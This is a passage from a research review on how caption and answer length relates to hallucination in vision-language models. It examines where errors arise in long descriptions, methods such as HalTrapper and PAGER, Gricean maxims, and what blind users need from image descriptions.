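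In this example, added detail did not raise the error rate. However, the example compares a model before and after further training, which may have made the model more accurate at any given length.

The choice of unit can reverse a result. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that differed only in their training data. The researchers' company, DatologyAI, selected the data for one model, so it has an interest in the outcome. A language model split each caption into claims and checked them against reference captions.

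| | Selected data | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 993 | 2,449 |
| Unsupported claims per caption | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Unsupported claims per 1,000 characters | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 83.3% | 81.5% |

The shorter captions have fewer errors in total but twice as many per character. Leavitt and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy per character as essentially the same, which is inconsistent with these figures. The models' error rates are nearly equal per claim. The longer captions apparently spread a similar number of checkable claims over two and a half times as much text, so measuring errors per character makes wordy writing look accurate.

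The same study included 14 models with one to four billion parameters, including several from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 series. A simple measure checked whether each word of a caption appeared in the reference captions, and it gave a correlation of 0.94 between length and error rate. When the study checked claims instead of words, accuracy did not correlate with length. The word-based measure had counted words like "identify" and "subject" as unsupported objects.

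The claim-based result is also limited because the judge did not see the pictures and left out claims that the reference captions did not address. Long captions probably contain more such claims, and some of them may be false. In the CapProbe results, effective accuracy hardly differed between short and long descriptions, but the questions were about things in the picture, so an invented object would often have gone unnoticed.

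Differences between models can also outweigh the effect of length. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that generate many tokens in parallel instead of one at a time. The model with the shortest captions, at 63.5 words, had the highest CHAIR-S, at 39.4%, while the two with the longest captions had moderate scores. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because a model can be less accurate than other models and still get worse as its captions get longer.

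### When training asks for more coverage

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* compares error rates at different lengths before and after training to reduce hallucination. In this method, a model writes descriptions and then answers yes-or-no questions about their claims, and training favours the descriptions with fewer contradictions. After training, errors still increased with length, but more slowly. One trained model hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%.

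In another test with LLaVA-1.5, the researchers required the preferred description to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. They scored the results on AMBER, a benchmark that measures the share of annotated objects a description covers and the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Training | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 36.4% |
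| Fewer contradictions | 50.2% | 10.3% |
| Fewer contradictions and no fewer claims | 57.8% | 25.9% |

The last model covered more than the untrained one and made fewer errors, so greater coverage does not have to reduce accuracy. Compared with the second model, though, its hallucination figure rose by more than the extra content would explain. At a constant error rate, 15% more content would have raised the figure from 10.3% to only about 12%. The claim requirement also removed 53% of the training pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

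Very long outputs from newer models show a similar trade-off. Leavitt and colleagues compared their two-billion-parameter model, which writes shorter captions, with Qwen3.5-2B, which writes out reasoning before it answers. Qwen3.5-2B's captions mentioned 80% of the target items, while the shorter captions mentioned 67%. But at least seven in ten claims were supported in 80% of Qwen3.5-2B's captions, compared with 90% of the shorter ones. Both gaps were smaller at four billion parameters.

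### Longer answers to questions

A question about a picture often has a short answer, so extra text can help only if it improves the reasoning. Leavitt and colleagues compared three kinds of model on 20 benchmarks, most of which use such questions.

| Model | Size | Tokens per answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected data | 2B | 42 | 66.0% |
| Original data | 2B | 56 | 54.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 169 | 69.5% |
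| Selected data | 4B | 33 | 69.1% |
| Original data | 4B | 60 | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 1,284 | 70.4% |

At four billion parameters, Qwen3.5 used about 40 times as many tokens as the concise model and scored 1.3 points higher on average. The results varied by task. At two billion parameters, Qwen3.5 was better by at least two points in four of eight groups of tasks and led by 17.1 points in mathematics. At four billion, it led by at least two points only in reading text and documents, while the concise model was ahead in four groups. Qwen3.5 did especially badly at pointing to objects, trailing by 24.6 points on one benchmark.

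Qwen3.5 had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The selected data produced more accurate answers than the original data, by 17.1 points before adjusting for length and 17.6 points afterwards, so brevity does not explain the gap.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of length. It first compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on questions that mainly require looking at the picture. One, for example, counted three people where there were four.

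They then varied the length of reasoning within the same model. One method set a token limit, and another added the word "Wait" to make the model continue. A third changed the model's internal numbers as it wrote:

s′ = s + α(s_long − s_short)

Here, s is the model's internal state at one layer, and s_long and s_short are its averages over long and short pieces of reasoning. A positive α makes the reasoning longer and a negative one makes it shorter.

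As reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose at first and then fell. Longer reasoning helped with mathematical questions, while short or moderate reasoning worked best for questions about what is visible. Removing the content of the reasoning made answers to both kinds of question worse. Strong changes to a model's internal state, whether to lengthen or shorten the reasoning, could themselves reduce accuracy, which would also produce a peak in the middle, but Liu and colleagues report a similar trend with the other methods.

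More recent work suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) names "divergent thinking" as a key cause of hallucination. Earlier studies had instead attributed hallucination to the model attending less to the picture as its reasoning grew longer. In *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), when the reasoning contained no hallucinations, the answer almost never contained any.

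## Where errors appear in a long description, and why

Longer descriptions have higher error rates partly because their later claims are less reliable. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) gives error rates for 4,989 claims in 1,500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the picture rose from 4.1% in the first claim to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% in all later claims. Only some descriptions reach a fourth claim, and their pictures may be busier, so this comparison could exaggerate the effect of position. But *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports that people who labelled 16,000 descriptions by InstructBLIP also found more errors towards the end.

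Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

- Mistakes accumulate. A model that has invented a horse may go on to invent its rider.
- The model relies less on the picture as its own text grows.
- The model runs out of things it can clearly make out but keeps writing, so it adds things that are merely likely.

Late sentences may be less reliable partly because they describe harder things. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) points out that models tend to leave details for the later part of a description. A model could misread a distant sign no matter where in the description the sign appeared.

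### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, had InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,000 COCO photographs in detail. They calculated two rates for each sentence position i, counting only descriptions with at least i sentences:

- R(i), the share of descriptions whose i-th sentence mentions an absent object
- R_first(i), the share whose i-th sentence is the first to mention one

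If later errors were only consequences of earlier ones, R_first should not increase with position. It did, so accumulated mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The increase is stronger evidence because R_first would fall if every sentence were equally reliable. With a 10% chance of error per sentence, it would be 10% for the first sentence, 9% for the second and 8.1% for the third, since more and more descriptions would already contain an error.

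Early mistakes still make the rest of a description somewhat worse. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, removed invented objects from the second sentence of descriptions and let the model continue. The later sentences contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. Doing the same to the third sentence had a similar effect. These results may exaggerate the effect of the mistakes themselves, because a sentence without invented objects probably differs from the original in other ways. For example, it might mention more conspicuous things and steer the rest of the description towards them.

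### Naming several objects at once

Covering many objects in one description could be harder than identifying each of them separately. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, drew red boxes around five objects in a picture and had models choose a name for each from a list of 50. The models either named all five in one answer or received a separate question about each.

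Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which they replaced the model's earlier answers with the correct ones before it named the next object. This test shows how much of the difficulty comes from the model's own mistakes. The table gives the accuracy of three sizes of LLaVA-1.6 on pictures with five different kinds of object.

| Model size | Five at once, own earlier answers | Five at once, correct earlier answers | One at a time |
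|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.2% | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| 34 billion | 14.4% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

All three models did worse when they had to name five objects at once. When their earlier answers were all correct, the drop in performance shrank by about half for the smallest model and a fifth for the largest, so earlier mistakes can't explain the rest of it.

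Correct text can mislead a model. In another test, the first four of five objects were of the same kind and the last was different, such as four apples and a plate. When the first four answers were filled in correctly, LLaVA almost never named the last object correctly and nearly always repeated the earlier answer. It named the same objects correctly 23% of the time when asked about them alone, and 19% when they came first in the list.

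Stronger models may not find it harder to name several objects together than separately. On pictures with five different kinds of object, GPT-4o scored 54.5% when it named them together and 53.7% when it named them separately. Two smaller models, MiniCPM-V and CogVLM-2, were also exceptions. A newer test, *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), found that models counted less accurately when a scene contained two or three kinds of object instead of one. But that test made the scene more complicated and did not compare joint questions with separate ones.

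An object's position in the list of five had little effect on errors in the LLaVA model that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely. This suggests that coming late in an answer isn't enough to make a claim unreliable, though a list of five names is much shorter than a paragraph.

### Does the model stop using the picture?

To measure how much a model relies on the picture at each step, researchers can compare its predictions for the next token with and without the picture. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, did this while keeping the request and the text so far the same. They measured the difference with the Hellinger distance:

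VD(t) = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the probability of token j with the picture, qⱼ is its probability without the picture, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the picture doesn't change the probabilities, and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability both with and without it. If a model gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10% with the picture, but 50% each without it, the distance is about 0.32.

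Anand and colleagues found that this distance fell drastically as the description grew. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports a similar fall while models reasoned about exam questions with pictures, and the attention weights on the visual tokens fell too. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to the picture also peaked in the first steps of long reasoning and then declined quickly. The researchers removed the visual tokens partway through and found that the models did not need them throughout. On video tests, they could remove up to 65% of the input tokens during the answer without lowering performance.

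The distance would fall even if the model used the picture whenever it needed to, so these results do not necessarily mean that the model neglects the picture. As a description grows, its text contains more information from the picture, which makes the next words easier to predict from the text alone. After "three girls are sitting on a sofa, each holding a game", most people could guess "controller" without seeing the photograph.

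Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this more directly by blocking attention from the answer to the picture and measuring the loss in accuracy. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted the objects of a given colour in a computer-generated scene, reasoning step by step. Blocking attention after the first 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens lowered accuracy only a little.

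But when the prompt listed every object and its colour, blocking the model's access to the picture had no measurable effect on accuracy, even from the start of the answer. When the list left out the colours, blocking access did reduce accuracy. So the model's need for the picture depended on what the text still lacked, not just on how much text there was. Osaka and colleagues did not test descriptions, but if the finding carries over, a model should still need the picture late in a description, because the text doesn't yet contain each new object.

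Some evidence suggests that the model relies too little on the picture when it makes mistakes. In *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), tokens for invented objects depended less on the picture than tokens for real ones. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports that LLaVA-1.5, when asked whether the objects in its own descriptions were in the picture, answered no about 10% of the time. Object detectors mostly agreed with these answers, so some errors concern objects that the model can recognize as absent when asked about them directly.

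### Running out of clear objects

The best-known work on the third explanation is by Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an early Qwen model and MiniGPT-4, another early open model, and had them describe 500 COCO photographs. For each object in a description, they calculated a position score:

position score = position of the object in the text / length of the text

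Each object is scored by its relative position in the description, so an object at token 80 of a 100-token description scores 0.8. Invented objects had higher scores on average than real ones, meaning they tended to appear later, which agrees with the other studies.

To find out whether length itself was responsible, Zheng and colleagues changed what the model had left to describe. They did this in two ways on 50 photographs:

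- They cropped each picture to a central square with about a third of the original area.
- They kept the whole picture but put two sentences describing it in the request, and then asked for other details.

With either change, the same model had less left to describe and began inventing objects earlier. Position alone does not easily explain this. Accumulated mistakes are also an unlikely cause, because neither change added mistakes for the model to build on.

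The two sentences may have had this effect because they made the request longer, which might have drawn attention away from the picture. To test this, Zheng and colleagues ran a further experiment in which every request had four sentences, with filler such as "It doesn't have to be important" where they gave less information. Invented objects still appeared earlier with one descriptive sentence than with none, and earlier again with two.

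Other explanations are possible. A request for "other details" directs the model to smaller and harder things from the start, and cropping can cut objects in half, which makes them harder to recognize. The position score is also relative to the length of the description, and an earlier average position does not mean more errors in total. The experiments show that what is left to describe affects where errors appear, but not exactly how.

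### Coherence and completeness

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the need for coherence is one of two pressures that lead the model to invent objects. Each new sentence has to fit the text so far without repeating it, so the model must attend both to the parts of the picture it has described and to new ones. When it can't find a clear new object, its attention spreads over the picture.

The evidence comes from attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the picture when it produces a word. Maps for real objects usually had a clear focus, which differed from object to object. Maps for invented objects were spread out, and two of them from the same description resembled each other more than two maps for real objects did.

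This similarity distinguished invented objects from real ones fairly well. With LLaVA-1.5, a randomly chosen invented object scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the position score. The share of attention that went to the picture did no better than guessing for this model, at 45%, so where the attention went was much more informative than how much went to the picture. The picture's share was somewhat more useful in the other two models, at 57% and 64%.

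The similarity could partly be a side effect of position, because invented objects tend to come late and any two late words might have similar attention maps. Comparing invented objects only with real ones at the same position would have controlled for this.

Errors also come from the pressure to be complete. A detailed description is supposed to be thorough and well formed, so a model that has run out of clear objects fills the remaining space with likely ones. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* notes that LLaVA-1.5 also follows fixed patterns, usually starting with a phrase like "This image features" and beginning a later paragraph with "In addition to". Once it has written "In addition to", it has to name something else, even if the picture contains nothing else worth mentioning.

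Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different requests for each picture and counted how often the same invented objects recurred. On average, only about 30% of mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in just one of the five descriptions, so the models evidently didn't pick objects at random.

The 30% figure makes repetition look more common than it is, because an invented object mentioned in five descriptions is counted five times. Out of 100 mentions, 30 would be of objects that appeared in only one description. The other 70 would be of between 14 and 35 objects that each appeared in two to five. So between 46% and 68% of the different invented objects appeared in only one description.

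The repetition also has several possible causes. The model could be guessing what usually belongs in such a scene, or it could be misreading the same shape each time. The repeated object could also be real, but counted as invented because the annotators overlooked it.

### Suppressing likely inventions

Zheng and colleagues used these ideas to build HalTrapper, which finds objects the model is likely to invent and makes it less likely to mention them. It looks for suspects in two ways:

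- It takes a finished description, replaces the stop token with "There is also" and lets the model add another object. Objects in the description whose attention maps resemble the map for this forced addition become suspects.
- It asks the model to imagine what lies outside the frame in eight directions. Objects that the model imagines, but does not give as part of the visible scene, become suspects.

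The model then writes a new description. At each step, the software runs the model once normally and once with the list of suspects next to the picture. With z for the normal raw scores and z′ for the scores with the list, the new probabilities are

softmax(2z − z′)

The list makes the suspect words more likely, so subtracting z′ lowers their scores. If "chair" has a raw score of 3 normally and 5 with the list, its new score is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. A word whose score is 3 in both cases keeps a score of 3.

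In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 described a museum clock and the signs around it in a picture, then wrote "there are a few other objects in the scene" and added a chair and a bottle. HalTrapper flagged both as possible hallucinations, and the new description left them out.

On COCO photographs, HalTrapper lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object (CHAIR-S) from 52.2% to 41.6%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated (CHAIR-I) from 14.6% to 11.9%. Recall stayed at about 80% and average length at about 100 words, so a model can make fewer errors without writing less. The gains were smaller for Qwen2-VL, a newer model, whose CHAIR-S fell from 50.3% to 46.1%.

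HalTrapper's success supports Zheng and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, though they take it as confirmation. Suppressing objects that a model often invents should help regardless of why it invents them.

### Unsupported detail in the middle, filler at the end

Counts of invented objects miss wrong colours and positions, as well as sentences that contain almost no information. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, looked for these too. They had six VLMs describe 198 pictures that came with detailed human descriptions. A language model split each human description into separate claims about objects, visual details, interactions and the scene. A second checked each claim against the VLM's description and quoted the passage that supported or contradicted it.

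The quotations link each claim to a sentence, and Hu and colleagues sorted the sentences into three groups:

- Supported sentences agree with at least one human claim.
- Contradicted sentences conflict with a human claim and agree with none.
- Generic sentences do neither.

They then divided each description into quarters by number of sentences. The table averages the results for the six models. Sentences with visual details or several claims count for more.

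| Part of the description | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

The contradicted share was 10.1 percentage points higher in the middle two quarters of the description than in the first. Hu and colleagues attribute this to models starting with the main objects, which are easy to get right, and then trying to add finer details and relations. The generic share was 17.8 points higher in the last quarter than in the first. Both increases occurred in all six models and were largest in LLaVA-1.5, at 22 and 38 points.

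In its description of an arcade machine, Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the six models, covers the controls, the wall and the floor, then ends with the generic statement that the image "captures a nostalgic moment of arcade gaming".

Newer and larger models do this too. Hu and colleagues found that the generic share rose from the first quarter to the last by 13 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not report the middle quarters for either model.

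The contradicted shares seem very high, whereas in the CapProbe test more than 92% of the judge's answers were correct for every model. Here, a single wrong detail can make a whole sentence count as contradicted, and visual details have extra weight, so the differences between quarters are more informative than the shares themselves. The labels seem fairly reliable, since two volunteers who compared 150 sentences labeled contradicted with the pictures found a real conflict in 139 of them. The researchers knew the volunteers, but the volunteers did not know which model had written each sentence.

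The generic label has a weakness too, because it includes true details that the human writer left out. In a sample of about 100 generic sentences from the ends of Qwen3-VL-4B's descriptions, the volunteers judged 88% to be filler, 8% true details and 4% wrong.

### A weak comparison with people

Hu and colleagues applied the same method to the human descriptions and found neither pattern. At least 93% of the text was supported in every quarter, at most 0.2% was contradicted, and the generic share was slightly lower at the end than at the start.

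But the researchers checked each human description against claims taken from that same description. High scores were nearly guaranteed, because a text rarely contradicts itself and almost any concrete sentence in it will have produced a claim. The comparison does show that the method doesn't automatically label the end of a text as generic. To find out whether people also get details wrong in the middle or become generic at the end, they would have needed to collect two people's descriptions of each picture and check one against the other.

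### Do errors peak in the middle or at the end?

Zheng and colleagues found invented objects mostly towards the end of a description, while Hu and colleagues found the most contradictions in the middle. In three of the six models, the share of contradicted content was lower in the last quarter than in the first.

The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Zheng and colleagues recorded where invented objects appeared, so a sentence about a nostalgic mood had no effect on their results. Hu and colleagues divided all the text in each quarter of a description among three labels, whose shares add up to 100%. When filler takes up more of the last quarter, the contradicted share can fall even if the remaining sentences are no more accurate.

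Leaving out the generic sentences makes the two studies much easier to reconcile. In the table above, 41% of the remaining text in the first quarter is contradicted, compared with 51% in the second, 52% in the third and 54% in the last. The share is higher in the last quarter than in the first for all six models. For LLaVA-1.5, which both groups tested, it rises from 42% in the first quarter to 70% in the last, though it is slightly higher in the third. The three models with fewer contradictions at the end made fewer specific claims there, and those claims were less reliable than the ones at the start.

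Filler also fits the idea that models run out of clear things to describe. Training on long captions discourages a model from stopping at that point, so it may guess at another object or say something vague. However, Hu and colleagues did not test this, and models could also learn vague endings directly from captions that end the same way.

### Training for different parts of the text

Hu and colleagues used the pattern they had found to design PAGER, a training reward for Qwen3-VL-4B that treats the middle and the end differently. Each human claim has a weight of 2 for a visual detail, 1.5 for an interaction and 1 for an object or the general scene. With W for the total weight of a picture's claims, the reward is the sum of four terms:

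- **Coverage:** (weight of supported claims − 0.5 × weight of contradicted claims) / W
- **Middle:** 0.3 × (weight of supported details and interactions in the middle two quarters) / W
- **End:** −0.2 × the share of generic sentences in the last quarter
- **Length:** −0.05 × log(1 + number of characters over the budget)

Hu and colleagues added a length term because the model started to repeat and reword heavily weighted details when they rewarded coverage alone. A fixed length budget made descriptions of detailed pictures too brief, so they set the budget at 512 characters plus 100 for each human claim. A picture with 20 claims gets 2,512 characters, or roughly 400 words.

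The penalty rises steeply at first and then levels off. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.23 for a description 100 characters over the budget and only 0.35 for one 1,000 over. Descriptions below the budget get no bonus for being shorter.

The table compares the original model with PAGER and with a version trained by the CapRL method, which rewards descriptions for helping a reader answer questions. Every sentence counts equally here. The lengths come from one of the two picture collections in the study.

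| Model | Rise in contradictions in the middle | Supported, last quarter | Contradicted, last quarter | Generic, last quarter | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.6 points | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 257 |
| CapRL | 12.5 points | 39.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% | 475 |
| PAGER | 3.6 points | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% | 412 |

PAGER reduced both problems. With generic sentences left out, the share of claims that were contradicted rose from 38% in the first quarter to 51% in the last for the original model, but fell from 38% to 35% for PAGER. Late claims can evidently be as reliable as early ones, even in descriptions that are 60% longer. Checking the claims with a language model not used in the training gave similar results.

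When Hu and colleagues replaced the separate terms for the middle and the end with a single reward that grew towards the end of the text, the generic share of the last quarter fell slightly further, to 30.7%, but the contradicted share was 29.1% instead of 23.5%. Rewarding the model for being specific late in the text had apparently led it to make things up.

However, PAGER's descriptions contain fewer facts per token than the original model's. On the collection used for the lengths in the table, the original model gave 5.46 facts per hundred tokens and PAGER gave 3.43. Multiplying these rates by the average lengths gives about 14 facts per description for both, so PAGER's 155 extra tokens added almost no facts by this measure. On the other collection, the total rose from about 12 facts to 14 with PAGER.

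Five volunteers ranked descriptions from PAGER, CapRL and a third model whose descriptions were much shorter, and they put PAGER's first in 78% of 500 comparisons. The comparisons did not include the original Qwen3-VL-4B, so they do not show whether people would prefer PAGER's longer descriptions to that model's.

PAGER also still has trouble ending a description. Its description of the arcade machine covers the screws in the cabinet and the grain of the wooden wall, then summarises the colours and textures already described. It then includes the sentence "No people are present" and ends with a statement that it contains no speculation.

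## What long descriptions do for their readers

PAGER's description of the arcade machine, down to the screws in the cabinet, would suit someone restoring the machine better than someone who only wants to know what game it is. Whether a description is too long depends on what its reader needs it for. Paul Grice made this idea part of his account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers follow four rules, or maxims. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, summarize them:

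- **Quality:** be truthful, and say only what you have evidence for.
- **Quantity:** give the right amount of information, neither too much nor too little.
- **Relation:** stay relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear and avoid ambiguity.

People can usually understand a speaker who breaks a maxim, but they have to work harder. The maxims of quantity and relation matter most for the length of a description.

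### One photograph, three requests

A photograph of a kitchen might show white cupboards, a sink under a window, a gas stove with one burner on, a tea towel close to the flame, a bowl of lemons and a cat on a chair. The accompanying table lists what belongs in the answer to each of three requests about this photograph, the last of which is for a description to go in a catalogue of holiday flats.

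| In the photograph | "What is this?" | "Is the stove on?" | "Describe it for the catalogue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room as a whole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stove | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lit burner | No | Yes | No |
| Tea towel near the flame | No | Yes | No |
| Cupboards, sink and window | No | No | Yes |
| Lemons and cat | No | No | No |

"A kitchen" is a complete answer to "What is this?" Someone who asks whether the stove is on needs a little more than a yes, because they are probably worried about fire and would want to know about the towel near it. A description for a catalogue has to be the longest of the three, but it can still leave out the cat.

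When someone writes only "Describe this image," the model has to infer what the description is for. A long answer is more likely to include what the person wanted, but they also have to read or listen to everything else.

### Does a longer description say more?

A longer description is useful only if the extra words add information. To test whether they do, Kapur and colleagues used 5,000 COCO photographs, each with the four kinds of description from the example of the three girls: a human caption, a padded version of it, a composite of all five human captions, and GPT-4o-mini's description.

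They measured specificity with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. For each description, they scored all 5,000 photographs and noted where the one described ranked, with rank 1 being the best. They repeated the test with smaller sets of photographs.

| Description | Mean rank among 11 pictures | Mean rank among 5,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own | 1.01 | 7.9 |
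| Composite | 1.02 | 12.2 |
| Human caption | 1.05 | 26.8 |
| Padded caption | 1.07 | 34.2 |

Padding made the rank slightly worse, perhaps because the original COCO captions were in CLIP's training data. The composites were still more specific than the padded captions after an adjustment for length. Longer human captions also tended to be more specific, apparently because people add words when they have something to add. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions showed no such trend.

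In the middle column, where there were only ten other pictures to rule out, a wrong picture outranked the right one for at most about 5% of the human captions. A short caption is nearly always enough to pick out a photograph from a small collection, and extra detail helps mainly when there are thousands.

Invented details did not generally raise the score. Kapur and colleagues took 37 accurate composites and had GPT-4o-mini falsify one detail in each, three times over. The mean rank worsened from 17 to 31. They warn that a distinctive invented detail could still go undetected.

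Researchers showed 30 participants 30 pictures each, with two descriptions per picture, and asked which description they would want if they could not see the image. Participants preferred composite descriptions both to padded captions of the same length and to the original human captions. However, they could see the pictures while choosing, and the instructions had warned them that some long descriptions contain less information than short ones, which probably made them more alert to padding than an ordinary reader would be.

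### Three ways to ask for less

Kapur and colleagues then added one of three length instructions to GPT-4o-mini's prompt:

- "Be as concise as possible."
- Don't exceed 200 characters.
- Don't exceed the average length of the human captions for that picture.

All three shortened the descriptions. The request for concision did not make them less specific, and it improved the rank by about two places. The 200-character limit gave ranks about ten places worse than the request for concision, and Kapur and colleagues say this difference holds when descriptions of the same length are compared. They suggest that a fixed limit may cut details arbitrarily, while a request for concision lets the model select the most important ones.

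One of their published examples suggests a simpler explanation. GPT-4o-mini's ordinary description of a living room has 118 words. The "concise" one has 98 and is just as specific because it cuts almost nothing. It names all the same objects and keeps the closing remark that the room appears "simple and organized". The version with the 200-character limit has 37 words and still lists the books, candles, vase, lamp, rug and framed pictures, but leaves out where the rug and the pictures are. A human annotator wrote, "A den with a table, chairs and a tripod camera." Even under a tight limit, the model compressed its inventory instead of picking out the main things.

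The experiment is also limited to one small model from 2024. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so Kapur and colleagues had to exclude longer texts. The 76-word paragraph about the three girls exceeds that limit once punctuation is counted, as do both long versions of the living room. The mean rank of 7.9 therefore describes only GPT-4o-mini's shorter answers and cannot show whether a 300-word description is more specific than a 60-word one. After the adjustment for length, the type of description explained less than 2% of the variation in rank, so the averages do little to predict the rank of any single text. Specificity also doesn't measure relevance, which Grice's maxim of relation requires.

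### Pointing out one object

The maxims are easier to test when a description has a fixed purpose, such as helping someone find one object in a picture. For *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) had people and models write such descriptions for objects in 1,485 pictures. Other people then tried to click on the right object and marked which words had helped. The researchers calculated the share of irrelevant words only from descriptions that picked out the object.

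| Speaker | Object found | Irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 92% | 9% |
| People, writing | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief | 52% | 53% |

GPT-4o's descriptions included unnecessary detail but often left out what listeners needed to identify the right object. Listeners found the object 83% of the time when it was the only one of its kind in the picture, but only 48% of the time when there were several. The model could describe a fire truck well without making clear which fire truck it meant. People often made this clear by giving the object's position, as in "The fire truck farthest from the camera." One model's answer about the same truck mentions the festive clothes of the people on board and explains what emergency lights are for.

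Asking GPT-4o to be brief removed many useless words but also some useful ones, so listeners found the object less often. If a model can't identify which details matter, shortening its answer isn't enough to fix it.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, also timed the listeners. Participants heard a speech synthesizer read each description, then clicked on the object they thought it described. Molmo, the open model trained on long spoken captions, generated the descriptions before and after several kinds of further training.

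| Speaker | Words | Object found | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |
| Molmo, no further training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Molmo, rewarded for success only | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| Molmo, rewarded if the listener's gaze reached the object | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Molmo, rewarded for each word that moved the gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |

The gaze in the last two rows is an estimate. Wright and Suhr trained another model to predict where a person would look after each word, then used its predictions to reward Molmo. They report 4.0 words and 80.0% success together in their abstract, but these figures come from two differently trained versions. The four-word version was not meaningfully more successful than the original Molmo, but its listeners found the object three seconds sooner.

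*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports on a game in which a model repeatedly describes the same photographs to a human partner. When the model was trained with a reward for success alone, its messages grew 7% longer over the game, much as rewards for answerable questions make descriptions longer. When the training also counted the cost of each message, the messages became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%.

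People shorten their descriptions in such games without being told to, because they can rely on what their partner already knows. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 89 pairs of people and AI models, found that models describing objects to a partner did not shorten theirs. A follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), tested whether newer models would do so when told the principle. Two copies of GPT-5.5 matched pictures of baskets over five rounds. When told to be informative but concise, which is close to Grice's maxim of quantity, the pair used an average of 710 words per round. When told outright to use very few words, they used 76% fewer and still matched 97.5% of the baskets correctly.

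GPT-5.5 could therefore do the task in far fewer words but did not infer from the general principle that it should. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as output format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole drop. The pairs also included no people, and two copies of one model may interpret each other's shorthand unusually well.

### What blind and low-vision people ask for

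Blind people often use VLMs for a specific purpose. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind users of Be My AI, an app feature that describes photographs and answers questions about them. They completed five tasks in a laboratory and then used the app for ten days in daily life.

Be My AI produced a median total of 242 words per interaction in the laboratory and 160 at home, usually over several replies. Participants typed or dictated a median of 20 words in the laboratory and 10 at home. The app describes the photograph first and accepts questions only afterwards. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation, because they often had to sit through a long description to reach what they needed. One, who was looking for her keys, said the app "gave me a bunch of information that I did not want".

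The long opening description often left out details that participants wanted, too, and in about 40% of interactions they followed up by asking for more. One participant, for example, heard that there were decorative pillows on a couch and had to ask what colour they were.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, tried the opposite design, an app built on GPT-4o that first gave a one-sentence description and let people ask for more. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it 551 times over two weeks and asked follow-up questions in 68% of cases. They rated their satisfaction 4.1 out of 5 on average.

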